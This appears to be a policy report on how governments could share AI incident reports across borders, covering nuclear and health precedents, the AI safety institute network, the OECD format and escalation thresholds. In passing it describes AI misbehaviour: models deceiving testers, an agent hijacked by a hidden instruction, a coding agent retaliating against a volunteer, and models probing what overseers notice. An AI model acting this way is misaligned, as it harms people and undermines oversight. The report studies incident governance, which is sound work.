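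Even then, neighbouring countries may not get an explanation. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government reported an accident to the IAEA. Other countries could establish what they most urgently needed to know, that the levels were too low to hurt their citizens. But they never received an official account of what had gone wrong, which operators of similar plants would have wanted.

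Many AI incidents leave no trace abroad. If a developer's internal tests show that a model has been deceiving its testers, other countries have no way to detect it. The exceptions are incidents that reach other people's computers, as the Hugging Face breach did, and faults in downloadable models, which anyone can test. Compliance with a duty to report would be reasonably easy to check in these cases, but nearly impossible to check for incidents that stay inside a laboratory.

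States license and inspect nuclear reactors, and the International Health Regulations oblige every country to develop the ability to detect outbreaks. An AI developer, however, may discover a failure that no official in its home country ever hears about. A treaty on reporting AI incidents would therefore depend on national laws that require developers to report them to their governments.

The likely sources of AI incident reports are also much more concentrated than those of reports on nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. About thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, and an outbreak can start anywhere, but the UN Panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Reports about frontier models would therefore have to come mostly from two governments, one of which opposes global rules. The other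 191 UN members could supply evidence about harm to users but little about how the models had failed.

The WHO's power to use outside sources is probably the best available substitute for the fallout that reveals a nuclear accident. An AI body with the same power could take reports from researchers, journalists, evaluators and employees, ask the government concerned about them and expect an answer within a day. This would raise the chance of discovering a withheld incident. It would work less well than it does for disease, because a hospital full of patients is hard to hide and an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement risks more by talking than most doctors do.

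### Starting with voluntary reports

Supporters of a universal body can reply that it doesn't have to begin with a binding duty or with the most sensitive incidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, but take narrow, practical steps and build on them. The piece suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours and a shared definition of a critical incident, which would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control. It presents the window as consistent with practice in nuclear power and public health, but the nuclear convention requires notice "forthwith" and the health regulations allow 24 hours. The proposed list also starts with the incidents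 that governments would find hardest to share.

The IAEA's history gives the argument some support. In January 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl, the agency published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents to report and what to include. The Soviet Union ignored them after the accident. But once the disaster had persuaded governments to accept a binding rule, diplomats drew on the guidelines to draft the convention in the summer of 1986, which helped them finish in a matter of weeks.

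A less demanding example is the IAEA's database of lost, stolen and smuggled nuclear material, which opened in 1995. Governments contribute voluntarily and decide how much detail to give. More than 140 take part, and they have recorded over 4,000 incidents. Each government benefits because material that goes missing in one country may turn up in another. The database shows that a UN agency can pool embarrassing information from rival governments, although most cases are minor and governments usually report on thieves and careless owners rather than their own failures.

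For AI, the equivalent would be low-sensitivity incidents that harm ordinary users, such as chatbots worsening a user's mental illness. The Panel has already documented this problem, it arises in countries with no AI industry, and a health ministry could describe a case without knowing anything about the model's weights. Governments that came to Geneva mainly for help building capacity might also find such a pool useful, since their officials would learn to investigate AI failures by writing them up for others.

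States would be much less likely to go on to report stolen weights or models that escape their developers' control. The database of nuclear thefts has run for three decades without leading to a general duty to report accidents with weapons. A modest pool of reports would still be useful for the cases it covered, and would give diplomats a draft to work from after a serious accident.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first promised to create the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, its current mandate covers no sessions after that one. Governments that want to extend the mandate could add the advisory body's line about voluntary incident sharing, and would then have to decide who keeps the records.

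## The network of AI safety institutes as a sharing channel, 2024–2026

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Union have worked together since 2024, first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now under another name. Their staff can read a model's logs, and some test frontier models before release. The Network is therefore an obvious candidate for exchanging incident reports, but so far its members have used it to compare testing methods.

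### From Seoul to San Diego

Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Governments then began to link these bodies in pairs. In April 2024, for example, the EU and the United States announced that the EU's AI Office and the American institute would work together on tools for evaluating models, according to the Atlantic Council.

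The wider network began at a second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its list of possible steps includes "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" and, separately, "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". The leaders did not promise to take these steps, and a government could take both without sharing incident reports, by monitoring incidents at home and sharing only information about models.

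The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but Kenya took the last initial place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is not a member. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" and lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their priorities. The members also affirmed the Seoul statement, which kept incidents as a possible area of work, but no one was assigned to it.

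In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The two founding institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

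The new name describes fairly accurately what the members were already doing, so they gave up little work. But an official who wants the Network to handle incidents now has to explain why that belongs under measurement and evaluation.

The Network has kept to the narrower purpose in 2026. In February the members published eight areas of agreement on how to run and report evaluations, but left open what information evaluators should share or withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul in July and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on automatically graded tests. The guidance excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also excludes tests of AI agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, both of which anyone investigating the visa episode would need.

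### Three joint tests

The members have worked together mainly on three testing exercises. The Network described the first two in *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (2024) and *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and the British institute described the latest in *International joint testing exercise*.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
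| Led by | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Open and closed models, names withheld |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Requests involving privacy, crime and intellectual property; hacking tasks | Agents at risk of leaking data or assisting fraud; hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
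| Main finding | Small differences in method changed scores considerably | Human reviewers found errors in automated grading, especially in less common languages such as Telugu and Farsi | The safer of two agents passed only about 57% of the safety tasks in its best language |

The first exercise is the most relevant to incidents. Three institutes gave the same mathematics problems to the same model, and Singapore's team recorded a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for the British and 96.4% for the Americans. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how they had extracted the model's answers and how much text they had allowed for its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Institutes investigating why a model failed in one country but not another would need to work in much the same way.

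Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the three teams needed no company's permission to exchange their logs. They would find this harder with a commercial model. In the third exercise, which included closed models, the published results identify the models only by letter. Leaving out the names does no harm in a study of testing methods, but a government warned about "Model B" could not find out which of its hospitals used it.

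The American institute helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the second, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the third. It remained in the Network. American officials attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Still, a pool of frontier AI incidents would lose much of its value if the United States took part in only some of the work.

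No government has publicly reported sending an incident record through the Network. Officials may discuss particular failures when they meet, but the Network has not announced a reporting form, secure storage or a list of emergency contacts.

### The case for using the institutes

Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that it prioritise topics that are urgent, important for safety, suited to the institutes' skills and likely to benefit from collaboration. Incidents meet these criteria rather well, because the evidence about one failure is often spread across several countries and the institutes employ people who could put it together.

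A ministry that received a technical account of how an AI agent escaped its controls might not know what to do with it. An AI safety institute could try to reproduce the failure and tell the ministry whether other models had the same weakness. It could also question the developer's engineers, whom its staff may know from earlier tests.

Existing agreements between pairs of institutes would help too, because two governments could test an exchange before involving the other eight. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

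### Access without authority

Most institutes cannot require companies to report incidents. The Future Society explains that governments designed them to give technical support, not to supervise companies. Developers voluntarily let them test unreleased models, and enforcement powers would undermine that relationship. An institute therefore learns of a failure if the developer chooses to mention it, its own staff find it or another authority passes it on. The Future Society found few established links between institutes and regulators, so a report that a company was legally required to file with a regulator might never reach the institute staff best able to understand it.

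The EU's AI Office is the main exception. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it. CAISI, the American institute, has no equivalent power over the same companies, most of which are American. After a serious failure at one of them, the AI Office could have a legal right to a report that the company could decline to give CAISI.

An institute that knows about a failure may also be unable to share it, because companies often give testers access only if they keep what they see confidential. If the British institute told nine other governments about a developer's near miss without permission, it might not get to test that developer's next model before release. In the earlier model of reciprocity, this raises the cost of sharing, c, especially for the institutes with the best access. Members without a frontier developer would risk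 less but have less technical detail to offer.

The change in mandates could either encourage or discourage the sharing of incident reports. An institute that concentrates on national security has little reason to collect reports about a recruitment model that rejects disabled applicants. It has more reason to share reports of stolen weights or of agents breaking into servers, the security incidents McGregor thinks governments should start with. But CAISI also has to promote American industry and influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. American officials would find it difficult to justify regularly sharing reports of American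 companies' failures on those grounds, unless they expected useful reports in return.

CAISI does work on incidents within the United States. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST, which includes CAISI, to help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. It described plans for updated cybersecurity guidance on the attacks and new recommendations on the other harms, particularly those affecting national security and public safety. These plans would help American teams respond to incidents, but they do not provide for reporting incidents to other governments.

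### The Athens Roundtable's requests

The most direct call for the Network to work on incidents came from the Athens Roundtable, the conference series that organized the London discussion of December 2025. Staff from national institutes and frontier AI companies took part in the discussion, and The Future Society published the resulting recommendations in February 2026. The recommendations drew notable support, but the participants did not formally agree on them.

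One request is for the Network to work with standards bodies on incident reporting standards that are "globally interoperable". Under such standards, countries could keep their own laws and forms as long as their systems could read each other's reports. Members would have to assign staff to the standards work, agree on a minimum set of facts to report, and persuade their regulators to collect them. Persuading regulators could be the hardest step, since most institutes have no say over what a regulator puts on its forms.

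The Future Society also wants the Network to coordinate the institutes' systems for monitoring and responding to incidents, with common protocols for sharing information. Each institute would keep its operational independence. Members would need a secure channel, staff to answer it and rules on who could see a report. They would also need companies' consent, or a law that made consent unnecessary. The recommendation leaves members to decide the hardest questions, including which incidents they must share and how quickly. If independence means that each institute decides for itself what to share, the institutes could share very few reports even with an excellent protocol.

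The experts met in London on 4 December, the same week that the Network's members met in San Diego and confirmed their focus on evaluation. In their July 2026 guidance, the members did not take up either request.

### Japan's incident response framework

The Future Society named the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) as an existing framework that institutes could build on. Japan's institute published it in January 2026 in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response*. AI-IRS is so far a concept for organisations that use AI, and governments cannot yet use it to send each other reports.

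The framework extends NIST's standard guidance on cyber incidents with two measures. Observability is how well an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and why. Controllability is how precisely the organisation can stop the faulty part without shutting down the rest. In one of the institute's invented examples, an AI agent that plans a company's production reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer insists the model is normal, the service provider blames an unexpected command, and nobody can establish the cause. In the better version, the instruction appears in the agent's logs, and a control system blocks the shipment while other work continues.

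The institute imagines another AI system, an "Incident Judge", inferring the cause and choosing what to stop. In the Network's third exercise, two models' judgements of agents' behaviour differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages the models were too lenient. Those models were from 2025 and newer ones may judge better, but a lenient judge could let the shipment go ahead.

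Japan's proposals for society as a whole come closer to pooling. The institute calls for common data formats, a shared response protocol and an "Early Warning Network" that would circulate vulnerabilities, signs of trouble and countermeasures. Access would be tiered, and members would share only the minimum necessary and have a procedure for correcting false alarms. The institute wants these rules developed with international coordination in mind. Nimura (2026) presented the idea in *AI-IRS* at the same NIST workshop and argued that such a network could catch weaknesses that spread as developers distribute a model.

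To adopt this proposal, the Network's members would have to agree on how to describe the parts of an AI system, and get companies to keep records of each part and of what the system did. They would also have to pay for a service to check warnings before passing them on. A hospital that uses a foreign model over the internet can log its requests and the model's answers, but it cannot see inside the model. Developers would therefore have to do much of the work, and most institutes have no authority over them.

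Japan and the United States would also have to reconcile their definitions. The Japanese institute counts unexpected behaviour that breaks ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or an organisation will tolerate. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an incident caused by AI requires harm. The visa episode would probably qualify in Japan but not under the American definition, since the State Department processed none of the applications. Deliberate fraud with a model that worked as designed might count in the United States but not in Japan.

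Nimura also proposed testing how ready an AI system is for incidents by recreating past ones, which would suit the Network's present mandate better. The Network's members could exchange these tests instead of the reports behind them. For the visa episode, a test might give an agent a practice form that fails to load, with a simulated government website within reach. Each institute could then run the test on the models its country uses, without learning which company had the original failure.

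The institute that built the test would still need an accurate account from the developer, and some tests would be dangerous to circulate. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but withholding sensitive material, such as data on chemical and biological hazards or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Tests based on ordinary agent failures would be easier to share, and the members plan to focus their next guidance on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

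## Common formats and thresholds for cross-border alerts, 2024–2026

Two governments could not simply combine their AI incident records, because they might count incidents differently. They might disagree on how to treat near misses, or one might file ten thousand similar complaints as a single incident while the other counted each complaint. They would also have to agree on which incidents were urgent enough to raise with each other immediately. The OECD published a common format for incident records in February 2025, and a group of researchers proposed thresholds for international alerts in April 2026.

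### Four definitions and one near miss

Organisations that collect incidents to study them use the broadest definitions. Perset and Aranda count almost any kind of harm but class near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database accepts both near misses and alleged harm.

Laws that oblige companies to report are narrower. Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead directly or indirectly to one of four results:

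- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is narrower still. It counts theft of model weights or loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

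*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a near miss that shows how much these definitions differ. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz accessed an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and around 1.5 million access tokens. The tokens would have let them impersonate agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers.

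| Definition | Does the Moltbook exposure count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as incident 1364 | It accepts near misses |
| OECD | As a hazard, and perhaps as an incident | Fraud was plausible, and exposing private messages may itself have broken privacy law |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | There was no known death or serious damage, though a breach of data protection law might count if an AI system led to it |
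| SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and no model deceived its developer |

The definitions also differ on how much AI must have contributed to an incident. The Moltbook fault was in an ordinary database, so Gomez and colleagues had only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause. The AI Incident Database accepts a case if AI was a necessary link in the chain of events, and the EU counts indirect causes. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to contribute materially to the harm.

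Even if countries shared a definition of an incident, they could still count incidents differently. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's model, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The AI Incident Database counts this as one incident and can attach notable cases to it as variants. A country whose police opened a file for each victim might count thousands. In the pooled data, that country would appear to have a far worse problem than one that used the database's method.

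### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common incident format lists 29 criteria for describing an incident or hazard. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's news-based incident monitor, and an OECD portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 to fill important gaps.

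| Group | Criteria | Compulsory | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, how the AI system relates to the incident, submitter, supporting material | Date, countries, system name and version, developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm | Amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 3 | None | People affected, human rights, related OECD principles |
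| Economic context | 4 | None | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | None | Role of the training data |
| AI model | 3 | None | Role of the model, usage rights, interaction between systems |
| Task and output | 2 | None | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | None | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

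A submitter can meet the minimum without giving the date, the country or the name of the AI system. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since someone refused a loan may not know which model the bank used. The minimum is too low for an exchange between governments, which would need at least the system's name and version to check for the same problem in their own countries.

The OECD lets adopters of its format make more criteria compulsory, but if two governments chose different criteria, their records would have gaps in different places. European CERTs had the same problem with the optional fields in IODEF. The OECD's format also has no field for stating who may see a record or for linking it to records of related incidents.

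The severity scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. It is more helpful because one government can file a near miss as a hazard, and another that wants only confirmed harm can filter it out.

### A completed record

In September 2025, Anthropic detected and disrupted a spying campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state. From the details in Gomez and colleagues' study, a record in the OECD's format might look like this, with the seven compulsory criteria first:

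| Criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Cyber-espionage using Claude Code |
| Description | A state-sponsored group ran Claude Code inside its own software to explore networks, find weaknesses, write attack code and steal data |
| Relation to the AI system | Intentional misuse |
| Submitter | The developer |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's published account |
| Severity | Serious incident |
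| Type of harm | Critical infrastructure; rights, because of the loss of privacy |
| Date | September 2025 |
| Countries | Several |
| Name and version | Claude Code, model version missing |
| Autonomy | Medium: people intervened only at key points |
| Action taken | Anthropic stopped the campaign |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank, because a full answer would help other attackers |

A foreign government would learn which product the hackers used, what kind of target they chose and that the AI did much of the work. It could warn its power companies and hospitals to expect similar attacks. But to find out whether any of them had already been targeted, it would need the indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the hackers used. The format has no field for these, although a submitter could attach them as supporting material.

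The government would also need the model version and the logs of what the hackers typed. Gomez and colleagues list as missing the details of how the operators deceived the model and any evidence that the same method works on other companies' models. Anthropic developed the model, detected the hacking, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims, but a government institute with the logs might be able to.

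Some entries depend on who fills in the form. One official might classify the hackers' occasional interventions as "human-on-the-loop", the OECD's medium level of autonomy, while another might choose "human-in-the-loop", its low level. If many records were like this, differences in autonomy between pooled incidents would partly reflect differences in officials' judgment.

### Who uses the format

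The OECD only encourages national authorities to test its format. Officials from the European Commission, NIST and the American AI safety institute were among the co-chairs of the expert group that oversaw the work, so some likely users were involved from the start. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, welcomed the format in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a step towards standardised reporting. But the OECD names no government that has adopted it for official reports.

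The clearest user of the common format is the OECD's own monitor, which labels news stories with some of the format's criteria. The AI Incident Database works with the OECD but has its own classification schemes. The OECD also planned to let people submit incidents to the monitor in the common format, which would have been the format's first proper test. In December 2026, 22 months after publishing the format, the OECD was still developing this service.

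### The monitor and its limits

The monitor uses a news feed from Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model filters out AI stories that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a summary and fill in details such as the country and type of harm. It also groups the event with similar ones. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

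In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,000 entries. The models classify a broad range of news as hazards. The entries for 12 November include an Israeli company's new cruise missile, a German drone-software company's $30 million fundraising and a speech about jobs by a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Two entries cover suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean exam for tax accountants. A government that used these entries to count hazards would mostly be measuring what journalists wrote about and how the models sorted it.

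The OECD does not verify the news stories in its monitor, which it describes as a starting point. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sensibly treats the entries as evidence of changing media attention. Media attention can be misleading even as a rough guide to harm. Gomez and colleagues note that reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025, although there was no evidence that the problem had improved.

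A government's confidential report could contain the model version, the logs and near misses that never became public. Journalists rarely have these, so classifying their stories better would not supply them. The monitor could still help members of a pool notice when another government had submitted no reports about incidents its own newspapers had covered, and they could ask why. In the earlier model of reciprocity, this raises p, the chance of discovering a withheld incident, but only for incidents journalists already know about.

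### When to alert other countries

Governments with a common format would still need a rule for when to warn each other. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, developed one by reviewing SB 53, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and incident rules in fields such as health, finance and aviation. They began with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, judging each by its relevance, its precedents and whether officials could apply it with limited information. They arranged the eight in a flowchart:

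1. Was AI a cause? If this is uncertain, the case stays open while officials gather evidence.
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does a developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop its system? A yes to any of these means immediate escalation.
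4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, officials assess the related incidents together.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, they escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it spreading in a way that requires action abroad? If so, they escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, they escalate.
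8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could happen elsewhere? If so, they send an alert.

Escalation means mobilising an international response. An alert only passes on information or offers help. The proposal leaves open which institution would receive either.

The third step departs most from existing law. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is reportable only once someone has been hurt. The fifth step covers harm well below California's threshold of 50 casualties and gives officials more guidance than the EU's word "serious".

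The team tested the flowchart on ten real incidents and on variations of them. Five incidents led to escalation and two to an alert, and the team discarded the other three. One of those three, involving reported Israeli military targeting systems, was potentially the most severe of the ten. The team discarded it because it was military, which contradicts the proposal's rule that the second step excludes no field, so that no severe incident escapes notice. Before using the flowchart, governments would have to decide whether to exclude military incidents. The UN's decision to limit its AI bodies to non-military uses suggests that many would want to.

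### The Grok images, step by step

The case passes the first step because Grok clearly generated the images. It also passes the second. It triggers nothing at the third, because nobody had built a weapon, stolen weights or lost control of the model. At the fourth step, the team found that thousands of users were exploiting the same capability in the same way, and assessed the images together.

The fifth step is less clear, because Gomez and colleagues give the combined harm a severity of 3 in their detailed results, which is too low for escalation, but 4 or 5 in their discussion. The difference does not change the outcome, because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations and the case qualifies at the sixth step anyway. But if one team can score the same case two ways, officials in different countries probably would too, and for an incident confined to one country the score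 could decide whether other countries heard about it.

The visa episode would probably stop at the eighth step. Twenty unwanted visa applications would not have caused severe harm even if the State Department had processed them, so officials would discard the case. That threshold seems right for an emergency warning, but a pool meant for learning would need a much lower one.

### Missing definitions

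The confusion over Grok's score reflects a wider problem with harm that is hard to measure. The severity scale works best for deaths, damage and financial loss. It doesn't adequately measure humiliation, emotional dependence or a distorted sense of reality, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that it barely works for manipulation and psychological harm. The score also stays the same when the victims are children, although many countries treat such images of children as a separate and more serious crime.

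Loss of control poses a different difficulty, because it can be hard to tell whether a person directed the system. In February 2026, a coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun researched a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of bias. The team decided against immediate escalation because the developer could still have stepped in, but gave the case an alert because such retaliation could cause severe harm if many agents did it. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is unclear whether the case was misuse by someone who told it to retaliate or an early sign of a system escaping control.

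Incident databases may also miss the most useful warnings, such as a model quietly testing what it can access and what its overseers notice, because this behavior causes no harm to record.

Legal definitions can be just as hard to apply in an emergency. An official with a few hours to decide can't easily establish whether an AI system has breached EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing in advance on measurable proxies for such a breach and testing them in exercises based on real incidents. They argue that even imperfect working definitions would be useful now, since people could improve them with experience. Starting with imperfect definitions is probably right, because agreeing on a measure of psychological harm could take years.

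### Scattered data

Even with better definitions, officials would need the facts to apply them. A company can find a fault in its own model but usually can't tell whether a rival's model has the same one. Public databases are of limited help because more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer. Gomez and colleagues recommend that companies share at least the types and frequency of incidents they see, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, without revealing details of their models.

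Some of the evidence lies outside the AI industry. Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published propaganda intended for AI companies to collect as training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Four entries in the AI Incident Database concern the wider Russian campaign, and three of those incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors made the connection, which an alert system that received reports only from AI companies would have missed.

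Officials would also need to know which countries could handle an incident alone, because they must consider this at the sixth step of the flowchart. The 196 states bound by the International Health Regulations assess their own readiness for outbreaks every year, using 35 indicators. The team proposes a similar self-assessment for AI. It would at least give officials something to consult during an emergency, although governments have an obvious reason to overstate their readiness.

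### Slow patterns of small incidents

A threshold for single incidents can miss harm that builds up through many small ones. The EU's threshold for large-scale cyber incidents has this weakness. So do the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, since neither requires officials to add related incidents together.

The fourth step of Gomez and colleagues' flowchart groups incidents with a common cause. The incidents must fall within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, 60 days if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. This has a precedent in EU rules, which require financial firms to add up related computer failures over six months and check for such patterns every month.

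Grouping works less well for continuous harm. According to OpenAI's figures, more than 560,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. This problem already crosses borders, so a rule that escalated it once would keep escalating it indefinitely. One proposal is for governments and companies to agree on a normal level and issue an alert when the number rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud. Each developer currently decides what level is acceptable and how to measure it.

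This answer is only partly convincing. A 90-day window is short for a slow pattern, and investigators took months or years to connect the Russian incidents. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the flowchart has no way to reopen a window when new evidence links older cases. Setting a normal level also risks making a high level of harm acceptable simply because it is stable.

Both remedies also need data from several companies. A single developer can check whether its own incidents share a technical fault, but the team expects that only a central body could reliably spot the same behaviour in different companies' models. Governments could therefore start warning each other about stolen weights without a pool of records, since one developer can detect a theft, but they would need the pool to detect gradual harm.

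## What the law lets governments pass to each other

Officials need legal authority to send an incident report to another country. Companies file these reports under domestic laws, which usually limit who may read them. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, many governments will likely want such reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. But SB 53 does not explicitly authorize California officials to share them with other governments.

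### From a phone call to a treaty

The simplest way for governments to share information is informal contact. When NASA contacted Denmark's academic network about hackers in 1991, the two sides didn't have to negotiate an agreement first, and the Danes had no duty to answer or to keep the conversation private. Informal contact works well for warnings that contain only public facts, but it doesn't allow officials to share confidential reports they are otherwise barred from disclosing.

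A memorandum of understanding records what two bodies plan to do together. Britain and the United States agreed one on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their AI safety institutes, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) lists joint activities the two sides "intend" to carry out. Governments choose that word when they don't want a legal duty, so if one institute stopped sharing, the other could complain but couldn't sue.

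Cooperation agreements between regulators go further because they cover confidential files. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, but for years the FDA had to remove trade secrets from the factory inspection reports it sent. Congress changed the law in 2012, and the FDA could send complete reports once the European side signed a commitment to protect the secrets in August 2017. The FDA decides what to send, and the Europeans have to keep it confidential. Getting from the first arrangement to the full exchange took 14 years, although both sides already trusted each other's inspectors fairly well.

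An agreement on classified information sets rules for handling secrets, usually without obliging either side to share any. Japan and South Korea were due to sign one in June 2012, but South Korea pulled out less than an hour before the ceremony because of opposition at home. They signed in November 2016, within a month of reopening talks. Each country must protect the other's military secrets, use them only for the agreed purpose and get written approval before passing them to a third country. During a trade dispute in 2019, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, then changed its mind hours before the agreement was due to lapse.

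Treaties are the most formal option and can take years. Experts began drafting the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime in 1997, governments opened it for signature in November 2001, and it took effect in July 2004. Treaties can be much quicker after a disaster, as the 1986 nuclear convention was. The cybercrime convention requires its parties to help with each other's investigations and keep a contact point on duty at all hours. Article 26 also lets a government send another party information that nobody has requested and attach conditions, which bind the recipient if it accepts the information.

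The FDA's arrangement is probably the best model for a pool of AI incident reports. A memorandum between institutes is quicker, but it cannot authorise officials to disclose information that a statute requires them to keep confidential. The slow part in the FDA's case was getting a legislature to change the statute.

### Who may receive a report from California, New York or Brussels

Section 22757.13(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to send a critical safety incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. It isn't explicitly exclusive, but a court would probably treat it as complete, since officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security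 even when they share with the bodies on it. Section 15(e) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list and the same requirement to consider those risks.

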